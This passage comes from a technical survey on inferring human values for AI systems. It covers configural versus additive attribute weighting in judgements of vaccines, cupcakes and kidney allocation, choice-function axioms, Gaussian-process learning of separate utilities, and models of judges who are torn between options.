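where the highest and lowest are taken over the attributes in the description. The best-fitting ω was −0.21, which transfers 0.21 of the weight from the best attribute to the worst. Effectiveness has a weight of 0.17 when it is the best attribute, 0.38 when it is in the middle and 0.59 when it is the worst. Price starts with a weight of only 0.21, so it has almost no influence when it is the best thing about a vaccine. In separate fits for each student, 83 of the 104 had a value of ω below −0.01.

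One objection is that the judge's underlying impressions could still be additive, and bad vaccines might get similar ratings because the scale runs out near the bottom or because people use the numbers unevenly. Birnbaum's answer relies on earlier experiments in which people judged how likeable someone was from two adjectives. The pattern remained when people rated dislike instead of liking, used a 20-point scale, or drew lines instead of giving numbers.

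People also judged differences directly, and rated the difference between "loyal and understanding" and "loyal and obnoxious" as about twice the difference between "malicious and understanding" and "malicious and obnoxious", although the two differences would be equal if people were adding. In studies of investments and gambles, people's rankings violated independence, and rescaling the answers cannot remove those violations. These results make the objection much weaker, but the vaccine study did not include such a test.

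### What an additive learner would mispredict

Birnbaum's fitted values are enough to work out the errors of a learner who assumes a sum. Suppose the learner sees the fitted rating of all 60 complete descriptions and chooses the best possible value for every level of every attribute. Some of the results are as follows:

| Vaccine | Configural model | Best sum |
|---|---|---|
| $20, sore arms, 10% get sick | 8.9 | 7.8 |
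| $400, fevers, 30% get sick | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| $10,000, sore arms, 10% get sick | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| $20, sore arms, 50% get sick | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| $10,000, heart attacks, 50% get sick | 2.1 | 0.9 |

The sum is too low for the vaccine that is good on everything and too high for those with one serious flaw. For the worst vaccine, it predicts a rating below the bottom of the scale. It reverses the ranking in the second and third rows because high effectiveness and low risk can make up for a price of $10,000 when the scores are added.

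The learner would also give bad advice about what to improve. It would predict that cutting the infection rate from 50 to 10 per cent always raises the rating by 2.9 points. In the configural model, the same cut raises the rating by 4.5 points for a vaccine that costs $20 and causes only sore arms, but by 1.5 points for one that costs $10,000 and causes heart attacks.

Incomplete descriptions also cause errors. In a sum, adding favourable information can only raise the rating. But the configural model predicts that the rating falls from 9.5 to 9.1 when a judge who knows only that 10 per cent of people get sick also learns that the vaccine costs $20, the best price in the study.

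The fitted model also violates preferential independence. One vaccine carries a risk of heart attacks and has a 30 per cent infection rate, while another causes sore arms and has a 50 per cent infection rate. At $10,000 each, the model rates the first higher, 2.9 against 2.7. At $20 each, it rates the second higher, 4.5 against 4.0. No sum can reverse a ranking when only the shared price changes, however the learner rescales the ratings. But the gap at $10,000 is smaller than the model's typical error of 0.31, so the reversal is only a prediction, which somebody should test.

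### Three separate claims

"The judge has a utility function" can mean that one number explains the judgements, that this number is a sum of attribute utilities, or that each attribute has a constant weight. A judge who multiplies attribute utilities still has one number, but in expected utility it is not a sum. Averaging with constant weights is not adding either, because the effect of each fact depends on how many others there are. The students' ratings are evidence against both addition and constant weights. They are still consistent with one number explaining the judgements, because the configural model gives one number for each description.

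However, the study was not designed to test the first claim. Every student had to choose a point on a single scale, so a student who was torn between an effective vaccine and a safe one had no way to report that.

The weights people use can also depend on the question they are asked. Birnbaum describes experiments in which people judged the value of used cars from several estimates. They gave extra weight to the lowest estimate when judging what a buyer should pay, and to the highest when judging what a seller should accept. Similarly, people deciding whether to reward an employee gave more weight to the employee's worst performance, and people deciding on a punishment gave more weight to the best. A utility that a learner infers from one kind of question may therefore be wrong for another, even if it predicts every answer to the first kind.

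### Linear models of judges

In a well-known defence of the weighted sum, Paul Hoffman argued in 1960 that it can reproduce a clinician's judgements without describing how the clinician reaches them. Robyn Dawes added in 1979 that even crude weights, such as equal ones, often predict outcomes well if each attribute counts in the right direction. Pearl's *A Framework for Processing Value Judgments* (1977) calls the linear model the most widely practised and most hotly debated technique in the field. It cites reports that linear combinations of people's attribute ratings predicted students' success at college and the survival of patients with Hodgkin's disease better than the same people's intuitive judgements did.

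Pearl also suggests that people may have come to describe the world in terms of attributes that add up because sums are easy to store and calculate. This is speculative, and the students' judgements were not additive in price, risk and effectiveness, which are ordinary attributes.

The vaccine data support much of this defence. Across the 60 complete descriptions, the best sum accounts for about 93 per cent of the variance in the configural model's ratings. Any two rules that increase with every attribute also agree whenever one option is better on every attribute. So a sum may well be good enough for a learner that has to predict roughly how judges will rate vaccines like those in the data, or filter out clearly bad options.

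The evidence about students and patients is less relevant to learning values. Those tasks had right answers, and a linear formula could beat the judge by removing the judge's inconsistencies. If someone refuses any vaccine that causes heart attacks, however cheap and effective it is, a formula that removes this refusal loses part of what the person values. Pearl would partly disagree, because he treats a value judgement as a prediction of the person's future satisfaction, which experience can prove wrong. On that view, a linear formula could correct the judge's values too, but only if we could measure that satisfaction.

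A sum is least reliable outside the range of the data. Suppose a learner sees only the worst vaccine and the three vaccines that differ from it only in having one attribute at its best level. The configural model's ratings for these are 2.1, 2.3, 2.7 and 3.6. A sum fits all four perfectly, as it would any four such ratings, but it predicts 4.4 for the vaccine that is best on everything, while the configural model gives 8.9. If the learner instead sees only the best vaccine and the three that differ from it only in having one attribute at its worst level, the sum predicts −2.4 for the worst vaccine instead of 2.1.

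This matters when someone uses the learned utility to choose as well as predict. As the previous section explained, picking the option with the highest fitted utility favours options that the data cover poorly and whose utility is overestimated. Reward models with attribute weights, discussed later, have the same weakness if their weights are constant.

### Learning the combining rule

Another approach is to learn the rule from the judge's answers instead of assuming a sum. Pardeshi, Shapira and colleagues, in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, do this for weighted power means:

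M(u; w, p) = (w_1 u_1^p + ... + w_d u_d^p)^(1/p)

The utilities must be positive, and the weights are nonnegative and add up to one. In their setting, the u_i are the utilities of d different people and the judge is a policy maker, but the mathematics is the same for the attributes of one judge. The formula is a weighted sum at p = 1 and a weighted product at p = 0. As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the smallest u_i, so only the worst attribute counts.

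The flats from the first section show how comparisons reveal p. With equal weights, flat x = (4,1) has a power mean of 2.5 at p = 1, 2 at p = 0 and 1.6 at p = −1. Flat z = (2,2) has a power mean of 2 for every p. So a judge's p is positive if they prefer x to z, and negative if they prefer z to x.

Pardeshi and colleagues prove how the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows with the number of utilities d:

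| Data | Known weights | Unknown weights |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical scores | does not grow with d | d log d |
| Comparisons without errors | log d | d log d |
| Comparisons that are each wrong with probability ρ | log d / (1 − 2ρ)² | d log d / (1 − 2ρ)² |

Learning the exponent takes few extra comparisons, and most of the comparisons are needed to learn the weights. The bounds are loose, however. With three utilities and error-free comparisons, guaranteeing with 95 per cent confidence an error rate within ten percentage points of the best power mean takes about 2 million comparisons if the weights are known and about 20 million if they are not. These figures cover the worst case, and a learner may need far fewer in practice. Fitting a power mean is also harder than fitting a linear utility, because the loss is not convex. The problem becomes easier once p is fixed, and Pardeshi and colleagues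 use this in their algorithm, which they test on simulated data and on a charity's decisions about distributing food.

The method works only if the attribute utilities are already known, on a common scale. For any finite exponent p other than zero, a power mean ranks options in the same order as a sum of transformed utilities, w_i u_i^p (with the sign reversed if p is negative). At p = 0, it ranks them in the same order as a weighted sum of the logarithms of the utilities. So if the learner does not already know the attribute utilities, it cannot use comparisons to tell the effect of the exponent from the effect of the utilities' shape. Because a power mean with positive weights and a finite exponent ranks options as a sum does, it also satisfies preferential independence and could not reproduce the predicted reversal between the two vaccines. It can give bad attributes more influence, but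 it cannot transfer weight between attributes as Birnbaum's model does.

A flexible exponent does not help with a judge who was torn between options either. The coin-tossing Pareto judge from the first section picks flat x over y = (3,3) half the time, and over z half the time. With equal weights, the learner can explain the tie between x and z with an exponent of 0, and the tie between x and y with an exponent of about 2.3. No single exponent can explain both ties, because every power mean ranks y above z.

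## Learning separate utilities from choices among cupcakes

A judge who is torn between two options can show it if the learner lets them keep both. In a later example from Benavoli and Azzimonti's tutorial, Alice tastes cupcakes that differ only in how much butter they contain, on a scale from 0 to 1, and keeps the ones she likes best:

| Butter in the cupcakes on the menu | Butter in the cupcakes she keeps |
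|---|---|
| 0, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.5 |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.2 |

Suppose she cares about taste and softness, and keeps every cupcake that no other cupcake on the menu beats on both. Her choice C(A) from a menu A is then the Pareto set of A. Her choice from the third menu shows that the cupcake with 0.2 butter beats the other two on both attributes, and her choice from the second shows that taste and softness rank the cupcakes with 0.4 and 0.6 butter in opposite orders. The learner is given the amount of butter in each cupcake but no scores for taste or softness, so it has to infer both utilities from choices like these.

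### Which choices fit separate utilities

Some patterns of choice could not come from Pareto sets, whatever the utilities. Three conditions on the choice function settle which ones could:

- **Chernoff:** if A′ ⊆ A, then C(A) ∩ A′ ⊆ C(A′). If Alice keeps a cupcake from a menu, she also keeps it from any smaller menu that includes it.
- **Expansion:** C(A) ∩ C(A′) ⊆ C(A ∪ A′). If she keeps a cupcake from each of two menus, she also keeps it from the two menus combined.
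- **Aizerman:** if C(A) ⊆ A′ ⊆ A, then C(A′) ⊆ C(A). If some of the cupcakes she rejected disappear from the menu, she does not start keeping any of the other rejected ones.

A Pareto judge satisfies all three. If nothing on a menu beats a cupcake, then nothing on any part of that menu does, so Chernoff holds. If nothing on either of two menus beats it, then nothing on the combined menu does, so Expansion holds.

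The Aizerman condition also depends on transitivity. Each cupcake Alice rejects is beaten by another, which she either keeps or rejects because something else beats it. Following this chain always leads to a cupcake she keeps. By transitivity, that cupcake beats the first rejected one, and it is still on the smaller menu. Without transitivity, the condition can fail. For example, someone who prefers a to b and b to c, but has no preference between a and c, keeps only a from {a, b, c} but keeps both a and c from {a, c}.

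*Theory Choice_Functions*, in the Archive of Formal Proofs' collection of computer-checked proofs, shows that the Chernoff and Aizerman conditions together imply that removing rejected options leaves the choice unchanged.

The converse is more useful to a learner. *Choice functions over a finite set* (Moulin, 1985) presents the theorem that if a judge always keeps at least one option and satisfies all three conditions, then there are utilities u_1, ..., u_d for which C(A) is the Pareto set of A for every menu A. (The paper is a summary, and Moulin states that none of its main results is original.) So a judge's choices from menus can refute separate utilities, just as comparisons that violate negative transitivity refute a single utility.

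For example, Alice might reject b from {a, b} but keep it from {a, b, c}, because c makes b look good. This violates Chernoff, and no list of fixed utilities, however long, can reproduce it. Benavoli and Azzimonti mention a separate family of models for judges whose preferences depend on the rest of the menu.

Choices made with a single utility must satisfy a further condition as well as the three. If a judge with one utility keeps two options from a menu, the judge must keep both or neither from any larger menu that includes them. The Pareto judge in the first section kept flats x and z from {x, z} but only x and y from {x, y, z}. Those choices satisfy the three conditions but violate the further one.

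The theorem does not determine what the utilities stand for. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2023) describes someone choosing a laptop who does not yet know whether she will use it for simulations or office work. She may keep two laptops as options because each is better for one possible use. The same mathematics applies, but her utilities describe different futures instead of attributes she already weighs against each other.

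### Keeping whatever is best on one attribute

A different judge might keep only the options that are best on at least one attribute:

C(A) = the union, over i = 1, ..., d, of the options in A with the highest u_i

If there are no ties, this rule agrees with the Pareto rule on every menu of two, so a learner who only offers pairs cannot tell them apart. The rules differ when a menu contains a compromise, such as t below:

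| Cupcake | u_1 (taste) | u_2 (softness) |
|---|---|---|
| r | 0.2 | −1.5 |
| s | −1.5 | 0.2 |
| t | −1 | −1 |

A Pareto judge keeps all three. A best-on-one judge keeps r and s and rejects t, but keeps t when choosing from {r, t}, where t is softer, and from {s, t}, where t tastes better. This violates Expansion. The best-on-one rule still satisfies Chernoff and Aizerman, and Moulin's summary includes the theorem that these two conditions characterise it. Lahiri (1999), in *A Consequence of Chernoff and Outcasting*, attributes a version of this theorem to Aizerman and Malishevski (1981) and gives a simpler proof by induction.

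The best-on-one rule makes sense if Alice is buying cupcakes for two friends, one who cares only about taste and one who cares only about softness. It is less plausible when she is choosing for herself. If t scored 0.19 on both attributes, it would nearly match the best cupcake on each, but under this rule she would still reject it.

The choice of rule also affects how many utilities the learner infers. Without ties, a best-on-one judge with d utilities keeps at most d options, so under this rule the learner needs at least three utilities to explain why Alice kept all three cupcakes from her second menu. Two are enough under the Pareto rule. Every Pareto judge satisfies Chernoff and Aizerman, so the best-on-one rule can describe any Pareto judge's choices, but sometimes this requires extra utilities that don't correspond to anything the judge cares about.

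One convenient property holds under both rules. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, a paper on whether a robot would let a person switch it off, note that a single utility, the Pareto rule and the best-on-one rule all satisfy

C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ B)

when the set of options is finite. A judge can therefore narrow down a long menu in stages, and the order of the stages does not affect what is left at the end.

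### The probability of a choice

Alice can misjudge cupcakes that are nearly as good as each other, so the learner needs a probability for each choice she might make. The first section gave the noisy version of the Pareto comparison, in which the probability that a beats b on every attribute is

p(a, b) = Φ((u_1(a) − u_1(b))/σ) × ... × Φ((u_d(a) − u_d(b))/σ)

Benavoli and Azzimonti build the probability of a whole choice from these terms. For each pair of options that Alice keeps, neither may beat the other, which contributes the factor

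1 − p(a, b) − p(b, a)

For each option v that she rejects, at least one of the kept options must beat it. If she keeps a_1, ..., a_k, this contributes

1 − (1 − p(a_1, v)) × ... × (1 − p(a_k, v))

The probability of the choice is the product of all these factors. Alice does not have to say which cupcake beats a rejected one, because the second factor covers every possibility.

The tutorial works through an example with four options and σ = 1:

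| Cupcake | u_1 | u_2 |
|---|---|---|
| o_1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| o_2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| o_3 | −1 | −1 |
| o_4 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Suppose Alice keeps o_1 and o_2 from {o_1, o_2, o_3}, as a Pareto judge who made no mistakes would. The probability that o_1 beats o_2 is Φ(0.1) × Φ(−0.2), or about 0.23, and the probability that o_2 beats o_1 is about 0.27. The probability that neither beats the other is therefore about 0.51. The two kept cupcakes beat o_3 with probabilities of 0.74 and 0.76, so the probability that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.26 × 0.24, or about 0.94. The probability of Alice's choice is therefore 0.51 × 0.94, or about 0.48.

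Now suppose she keeps only o_1 from {o_1, o_2, o_4}. That is a mistake, because o_2 is better than o_1 on the second attribute. This choice requires o_1 to beat both others, which has a probability of 0.23 × 0.52, or about 0.12. The probability of the two choices together is about 0.057, and it would be close to zero if σ were.

The formula treats the comparisons within a menu as independent, which is only an approximation. The probabilities of the seven possible choices from {o_1, o_2, o_3} add up to about 0.99 instead of 1.

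For the best-on-one rule, the factor for a rejected option becomes the probability that it is not the best on any attribute. Benavoli and Azzimonti apply both formulas to cupcakes r, s and t. If Alice keeps r and s and rejects t, the best-on-one formula gives her choice a probability of 0.77 and the Pareto formula gives it 0.43. Someone following the Pareto rule without errors would have kept all three, but the Pareto formula gives keeping all three a probability of only 0.38. So when mistakes are this common, her choice from a single menu is weak evidence of which rule she follows.

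### Recovering taste and softness

The learner now gives each attribute utility its own Gaussian process prior and combines these priors with the probabilities of Alice's choices. The posterior was a truncated or skew Gaussian process for temperatures, but it isn't one here. Benavoli and Azzimonti therefore use variational inference, which looks for the normal distribution closest to the posterior.

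The simulation used 60 cupcakes with random amounts of butter and 200 random menus of three. Alice chose from each menu by the Pareto rule, using two utility curves hidden from the learner. The learner recovered both curves well, because Alice's choices carry information about each utility when she keeps them separate. It could not have recovered them from comparisons of summed utilities, as the room temperature example showed.

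Benavoli and colleagues point out that swapping the labels of the utilities leaves the probability of every choice unchanged, so the learner still cannot identify which curve represents taste.

A less obvious problem arises when conflicts occur in separate groups of options. Suppose two good cupcakes score (4,3) and (3,4) on two utilities, and two bad ones score (2,1) and (1,2). Both utilities rank the good cupcakes above the bad ones, but they disagree about the order within each pair. If the two bad cupcakes swapped scores, Alice would make the same choices from every menu, so the learner cannot tell which bad cupcake has its higher score on the same utility as the first good one. Smoothness can resolve this if other cupcakes, with amounts of butter in between, connect the groups.

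Assuming the wrong rule causes errors. Benavoli and Azzimonti generated choices with the best-on-one rule and fitted the Pareto model to them. The fitted curves had the wrong shape relative to each other and crossed in the wrong place, while a learner that assumed the best-on-one rule recovered the curves correctly. (The crossing point is a rough measure of error, because adding a constant to one curve moves it without changing any choice.)

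The example of r, s and t shows how such errors arise. When Alice rejects t from {r, s, t}, a Pareto learner infers that r or s probably beats t on both attributes. It then tends to predict that she rejects t from {r, t} or from {s, t}, although she would keep t in both cases.

### Tests on larger problems

Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Learning Choice Functions via Pareto-Embeddings*, introduced this approach with a neural network. The network maps the features of each option to a point whose coordinates act as attribute utilities, and it predicts that the judge will keep the Pareto set of these points. (They use the version of the Pareto rule that allows ties.) Because a Pareto set changes in jumps as the points move, they train the network on a smoother measure of error. For an option b that the judge kept and any other option a on the menu, the penalty is

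max(0, min_i (1 + u_i(a) − u_i(b)))

which disappears once b is ahead of a by at least 1 on some attribute. For a rejected option v, the penalty is

min_a Σ_i max(0, 1 + u_i(v) − u_i(a))

which disappears once some other option is ahead of v by at least 1 on every attribute. Two further terms keep the points near zero and encourage options with similar features to have similar utilities. Removing the similarity term made the predictions significantly worse.

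They tested the network on 14 problems, most of them standard benchmarks for optimising several objectives at once. Each problem had 40,960 menus of ten options, and the correct choice was the Pareto set under the problem's own objectives. They scored the network by averaging the share of kept options and the share of rejected options that it identified correctly, so random guessing would score 50 per cent. The network scored above 50 per cent on all 14 problems and above 90 per cent on five. It always used two utilities, even though some problems had five objectives.

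Benavoli and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten of these problems with a Gaussian process for each utility, and gave both methods the true number of objectives. The Gaussian processes predicted the choices significantly better. They report that the network often failed to find utilities that fitted even its training data, and illustrate this with a judge who has only one utility. A network with two utilities learned a different wrong answer depending on its random starting point, while two Gaussian processes both learned the correct curve.

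They also compared judges who may keep both options with judges who must pick one. They used five datasets in which every item has three measured outputs, such as the roughness, strength and elongation of 3D-printed parts. They treated these outputs as attribute utilities and generated an answer for every pair of items. The model with separate utilities, which learned from answers that included "both", predicted 88 to 93 per cent of the remaining answers.

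For the single-utility model, they turned each conflict into a forced comparison. Accuracy was between 74 and 84 per cent when a coin toss settled the conflicts, and between 83 and 93 per cent when the item that was better on two of the three outputs won. With the second method, the single-utility model was the more accurate one on one dataset, at 93 per cent against 91.

The two models were predicting different kinds of answers, so these percentages don't cleanly measure how much allowing the answer "both" helps. The ways of settling conflicts also put a single utility at a disadvantage, because it can't predict a coin toss or represent a cycle. Majority answers can form a cycle, for example with items scoring (3,1,2), (2,3,1) and (1,2,3). Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that if the judge settled conflicts with a weighted sum, the single-utility model would be among the best.

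None of these experiments used choices made by people. The measurements in the five datasets are real or come from engineering models, but a computer made the choices by applying the Pareto rule to them. The results show that the methods can recover separate utilities when the judge has them, but they don't show how often people choose this way.

### How many utilities

The learner usually does not know how many attributes matter to the judge. Benavoli and colleagues start with one utility and add more until the leave-one-out score stops improving. Each menu contributes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the judge's choice from that menu after learning from all the others, and the score is the sum of these logarithms.

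Refitting the model without each menu in turn would be slow, so they reuse samples from a single fit. To approximate leaving a menu out, they weight each sample by one divided by the probability it assigns to the choice from that menu. They smooth the largest weights because a few very large ones could make the estimate unstable.

The table shows some of the scores, where numbers closer to zero are better. One column is for a simulated judge that had two utilities and chose from 50 menus of three options. The other two columns use datasets with three outputs.

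| Number of utilities | Simulated judge | 3D printing | Vehicle safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −882 | −16,335 | −12,692 |
| 2 | −34 | −186 | −272 |
| 3 | −42 | −152 | −174 |
| 4 | −50 | −160 | −179 |

The best score in each column is at the true number of utilities. This was also the case in the other simulations and on all five datasets, in each of five repetitions. Choosing slightly too many utilities seems to do little harm. In a separate simulation with three true utilities, accuracy rose until the model had three and then stayed level up to five.

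The terrible scores for one utility are weaker evidence against a single utility than they look. With d = 1, the factor for keeping two options is 1 − Φ(z) − Φ(−z), which is zero for every z. The model therefore gives zero probability to keeping two cupcakes, and even one such choice should rule it out. (The scores in the table are presumably finite only because of numerical approximation.) The model would also score terribly on a judge who has a single utility but keeps both cupcakes when they seem equally good. So the score can help to choose between two utilities and three, but it can't show whether the judge has more than one.

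### What is lost when nothing is added

Separate utilities leave many pairs of options unranked, and the problem grows quickly with the number of attributes. Suppose the d attribute utilities of two random cupcakes are independent and never tie. The first cupcake beats the second on every attribute with probability 2^(−d), and the second beats the first with the same probability. The chance that the two are comparable is therefore

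2 × 2^(−d) = 2^(1−d)

The Pareto set grows accordingly:

| Attributes | Share of pairs that are comparable | Average number kept from ten | Information in one answer about a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2.9 | 1.5 bits |
| 3 | 1/4 | 5.1 | 1.1 bits |
| 5 | 1/16 | 8.1 | 0.4 bits |

With five attributes, a learner who knew Alice's separate utilities perfectly could eliminate only about two of ten random cupcakes, while an additive learner would rank all ten.

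The last column shows the expected information, in bits, from one error-free answer about a random pair. One bit is the information in a fair coin toss. With two attributes, Alice's answers are more informative than forced comparisons, which carry at most one bit, because she can also answer "both". With five attributes, she answers "both" 15 times out of 16, so the learner can usually predict her answer and learns little from it.

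These figures depend on taste and softness being independent. If they are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, two thirds of pairs are comparable, and with a correlation of −0.5, one third are. If a shop has dropped every cupcake that another beats on both attributes, no comparable pairs remain.

The probit version has an additional problem with options that are equally good. If two cupcakes have identical utilities, each factor in p(a, b) is Φ(0) = 1/2. The model then gives the answer "conflict" a probability of

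1 − 2 × 2^(−d) = 1 − 2^(1−d)

whatever the value of σ. That is 50 per cent for two attributes and 94 per cent for five. By comparison, the real conflict between flats x and y in the first section had a probability of 83 per cent. A learner who sees Alice keep both cupcakes therefore cannot tell from that answer whether she is indifferent or torn. (The sections on moral judgements and on reinforcement learning discuss models with separate answers for the two.)

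A follow-up question can help show why Alice keeps both a and b. Suppose the baker then improves cupcake a slightly on both attributes. If Alice was indifferent, she should now prefer a. If b is much softer than a, she should still keep both. But she might also keep both because she cannot taste such a small improvement.

### Telling conflict from small differences

As the first section explained, a judge with a single utility who misses small differences can look like a Pareto judge. In 1956 Duncan Luce described such a judge with a threshold δ > 0:

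a ≻ b if and only if u(a) > u(b) + δ

The judge prefers one option to another only when the difference between them is more than δ, and otherwise keeps both. This preference is transitive, so choices based on it satisfy Chernoff, Expansion and Aizerman. By Moulin's theorem, there is then a list of utilities whose Pareto sets match all of the judge's choices. A learner can therefore find several utilities that fit the choices perfectly even though the judge has only one utility and tastes imprecisely. Violating any of the three conditions would rule out separate utilities, but satisfying them is not evidence that the judge has more than one.

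Four cupcakes can separate the two explanations:

| Cupcake | u_1 (taste) | u_2 (softness) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 2 |
| b | 9 | 1 |
| c | 2 | 10 |
| d | 1 | 9 |

A Pareto judge prefers a to b and c to d. But a and d are incomparable because a tastes better and d is softer. The same kind of tradeoff makes c and b incomparable.

No single utility with a constant threshold can produce these four answers. The two preferences require u(a) > u(b) + δ and u(c) > u(d) + δ, and adding them gives

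u(a) + u(c) > u(b) + u(d) + 2δ

Since the judge does not prefer a to d or c to b, we also have u(a) ≤ u(d) + δ and u(c) ≤ u(b) + δ. Adding these gives

u(a) + u(c) ≤ u(b) + u(d) + 2δ

which contradicts the first result.

The argument still works if the threshold varies with the option the judge would have to reject. Let δ_b and δ_d be the thresholds for b and d. The judge prefers c to d but not a to d, so u(c) is above u(d) + δ_d and u(a) is not. Therefore u(c) > u(a). Since u(a) is above u(b) + δ_b, the judge would also have to prefer c to b.

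A second pattern rules out a constant threshold. Suppose Alice prefers a first cupcake to a second and the second to a third, but finds a fourth incomparable to all three. Scores of (3,3), (2,2), (1,1) and (0,10) would produce this pattern. In a threshold model, the first and third cupcakes are more than 2δ apart, so no fourth cupcake can be within δ of both.

If the learner finds neither pattern, Alice may still have more than one utility, because the learner may not have offered the right cupcakes. The three flats alone, for example, fit both explanations.

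Mistakes also complicate the test. With the probit formula and σ = 1, a Pareto judge would prefer a to b only 71 per cent of the time, and would give all four expected answers about half the time. A threshold judge could also give these answers by mistake. So the learner should repeat the test with many sets of cupcakes, and make the gaps between a and b and between c and d large enough for Alice to notice reliably.

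Even if the pattern is reliable, a single utility could still explain it in another way. The totals for a, b, c and d are 12, 10, 12 and 10. Suppose Alice adds taste and softness but finds similar cupcakes easier to compare than very different ones. She might notice the gap of 2 between a and b, which are alike, but miss the same gap between a and d. Her threshold would then depend on both cupcakes in the pair, and the proof does not cover this case. To test this explanation, the baker can keep improving the taste of a while leaving its softness at 2. If Alice adds, she should prefer a to d once the gap in totals is large enough, whereas a Pareto judge will keep both as long as d is softer.

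## Moral judgements about kidneys and trolleys when the judge is torn

In the cupcake model, Alice keeps both cupcakes whether she values them equally or is torn between them. She is torn very easily, because even the smallest disadvantage on one attribute stops her from preferring a cupcake. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) proposes a model that changes both of these things. The judge in this model trades attributes off when one side is clearly stronger, is torn when strong reasons on the two sides nearly balance, and is indifferent when there is hardly any reason on either side.

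They apply it to questions about what an automated system should do, such as which people a runaway trolley should spare or which patient should get a kidney. They call the things the judge cares about priorities. Each priority j has a utility u_j and a weight ω_j, and the weights add up to one. In a question about a single case, most priorities work like the attribute utilities of earlier sections. (Others concern a whole decision rule and come later.)

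### Keeping the evidence in two sums

Suppose the judge has to choose between a and b, and let δ_j = u_j(a) − u_j(b). The evidence for a and the evidence for b are

s⁺ = Σ ω_j max(δ_j, 0)

s⁻ = Σ ω_j max(−δ_j, 0)

A learner who assumes addition needs only the difference between these sums. Flanigan and Si use the total as well:

r = s⁺ + s⁻

κ = s⁺ − s⁻

Two thresholds, τ_r and τ_κ, then determine the judge's state of mind:

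- If r < τ_r, the judge is indifferent.
- If r ≥ τ_r and κ ≥ τ_κ r, the judge prefers a.
- If r ≥ τ_r and −κ ≥ τ_κ r, the judge prefers b.
- In the remaining cases, the judge is torn.

One of their examples is a choice between sparing the judge's mother and sparing 1,000 strangers. The weights, values and thresholds below are invented. The judge weights family at 0.5, the number of lives at 0.4 and property at 0.1. Sparing the mother is worth 1 on family, sparing the 1,000 strangers is worth about 1 on lives, and sparing smaller groups of strangers is worth proportionally less. Both thresholds are 0.25.

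| Spare a or b? | s⁺ | s⁻ | r | κ | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother or 1,000 strangers | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | torn |
| Mother or 500 strangers | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | prefers a |
| Parked bicycle or plastic bag | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | indifferent |

The first and last questions have the same difference, 0.1, so a learner who uses only κ has to treat them alike.

In the noisy version, the judge makes fewer mistakes as the parameter β increases. Let h(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). When r ≥ τ_r, the judge answers "a" with probability h(β(κ − τ_κ r)), answers "b" with probability h(β(−κ − τ_κ r)), and otherwise reports a conflict. With β = 10 and a choice between the mother and the 1,000 strangers, this judge reports a conflict 74 per cent of the time, spares the mother 22 per cent and spares the strangers 4 per cent.

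If both thresholds are zero, the probability of "a" becomes h(βκ) and that of "b" becomes h(−βκ). These add up to one, so the judge never reports indifference or conflict. Since κ = Σ ω_j δ_j is the difference between two weighted sums, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The judge now spares the mother 73 per cent of the time and the bicycle just as often.

### Between addition and the Pareto comparison

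Rearranging κ ≥ τ_κ r shows what the second threshold does. If τ_r is zero, the judge prefers a exactly when

s⁺ ≥ c s⁻, where c = (1 + τ_κ)/(1 − τ_κ)

With τ_κ = 0.25, the judge prefers option a to option b when the evidence for a is at least c = 5/3 times the evidence against it. Option a then stays ahead even if we multiply the weight of every opposing priority by c or, equivalently, if we raise or lower each priority's weight by any factor up to √c (about 1.3). The judge is torn when some of these changes put a ahead and others put b ahead.

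At τ_κ = 0, c is 1 and the judge simply adds. As τ_κ approaches 1, c grows without limit, and at τ_κ = 1 the judge prefers an option only if no priority with a positive weight opposes it. Apart from exact ties, this is the weaker Pareto rule from the first section. In the example of the flats, with equal weights for quiet and light, the judge ranks the flats y, x, z as long as τ_κ is at most 1/3. Above 1/3, the judge is torn between x and each of the others, as a Pareto judge would be.

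The preference is transitive for any τ_κ if τ_r, the threshold for indifference, is zero. A positive τ_r can make it intransitive. For example, a judge with two equally weighted priorities and thresholds of 0.25 might face options scoring (0.45, 0.2), (0, 0.45) and (0.25, 0). The judge prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, but is indifferent between the first and the third because they differ by only 0.2 on each priority. The judge would keep only the first option when choosing from all three, but would keep both the first and the third when choosing between those two. This violates the Aizerman condition, so no fixed list of utilities compared by the Pareto rule could reproduce these choices.

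### What people do with hard choices

The model would matter little if people rarely felt torn. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed people about who should get a kidney. One question was whether to choose a patient with one dependent who would live 10 more years or a patient with no dependents who would live 20 more years. One participant worried about the difference between leaving behind a child and a young adult, and said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

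Flanigan and Si checked 20 of these interviews, each with three comparisons, for signs of indecision. They counted statements that the choice was hard, changes of mind, arguing back and forth, hedging, and discomfort at having to choose. Of the 20 people, 18 showed at least one sign, and 8 did so on at least two of the three questions. This shows that hesitation is common, but the criteria are broad. Someone who says "probably" may just be careful, and people explaining their reasoning in an interview have more chances to hedge than people answering a survey.

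In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when people can decline to choose. They asked 15 questions about pairs of kidney patients. One group of 62 people could answer "flip a coin", while another of 60 had to pick a patient. For each question, the majority patient is the one who got more votes.

| Group | Majority patient | Minority patient | Flip a coin |
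|---|---|---|---|
| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | – |

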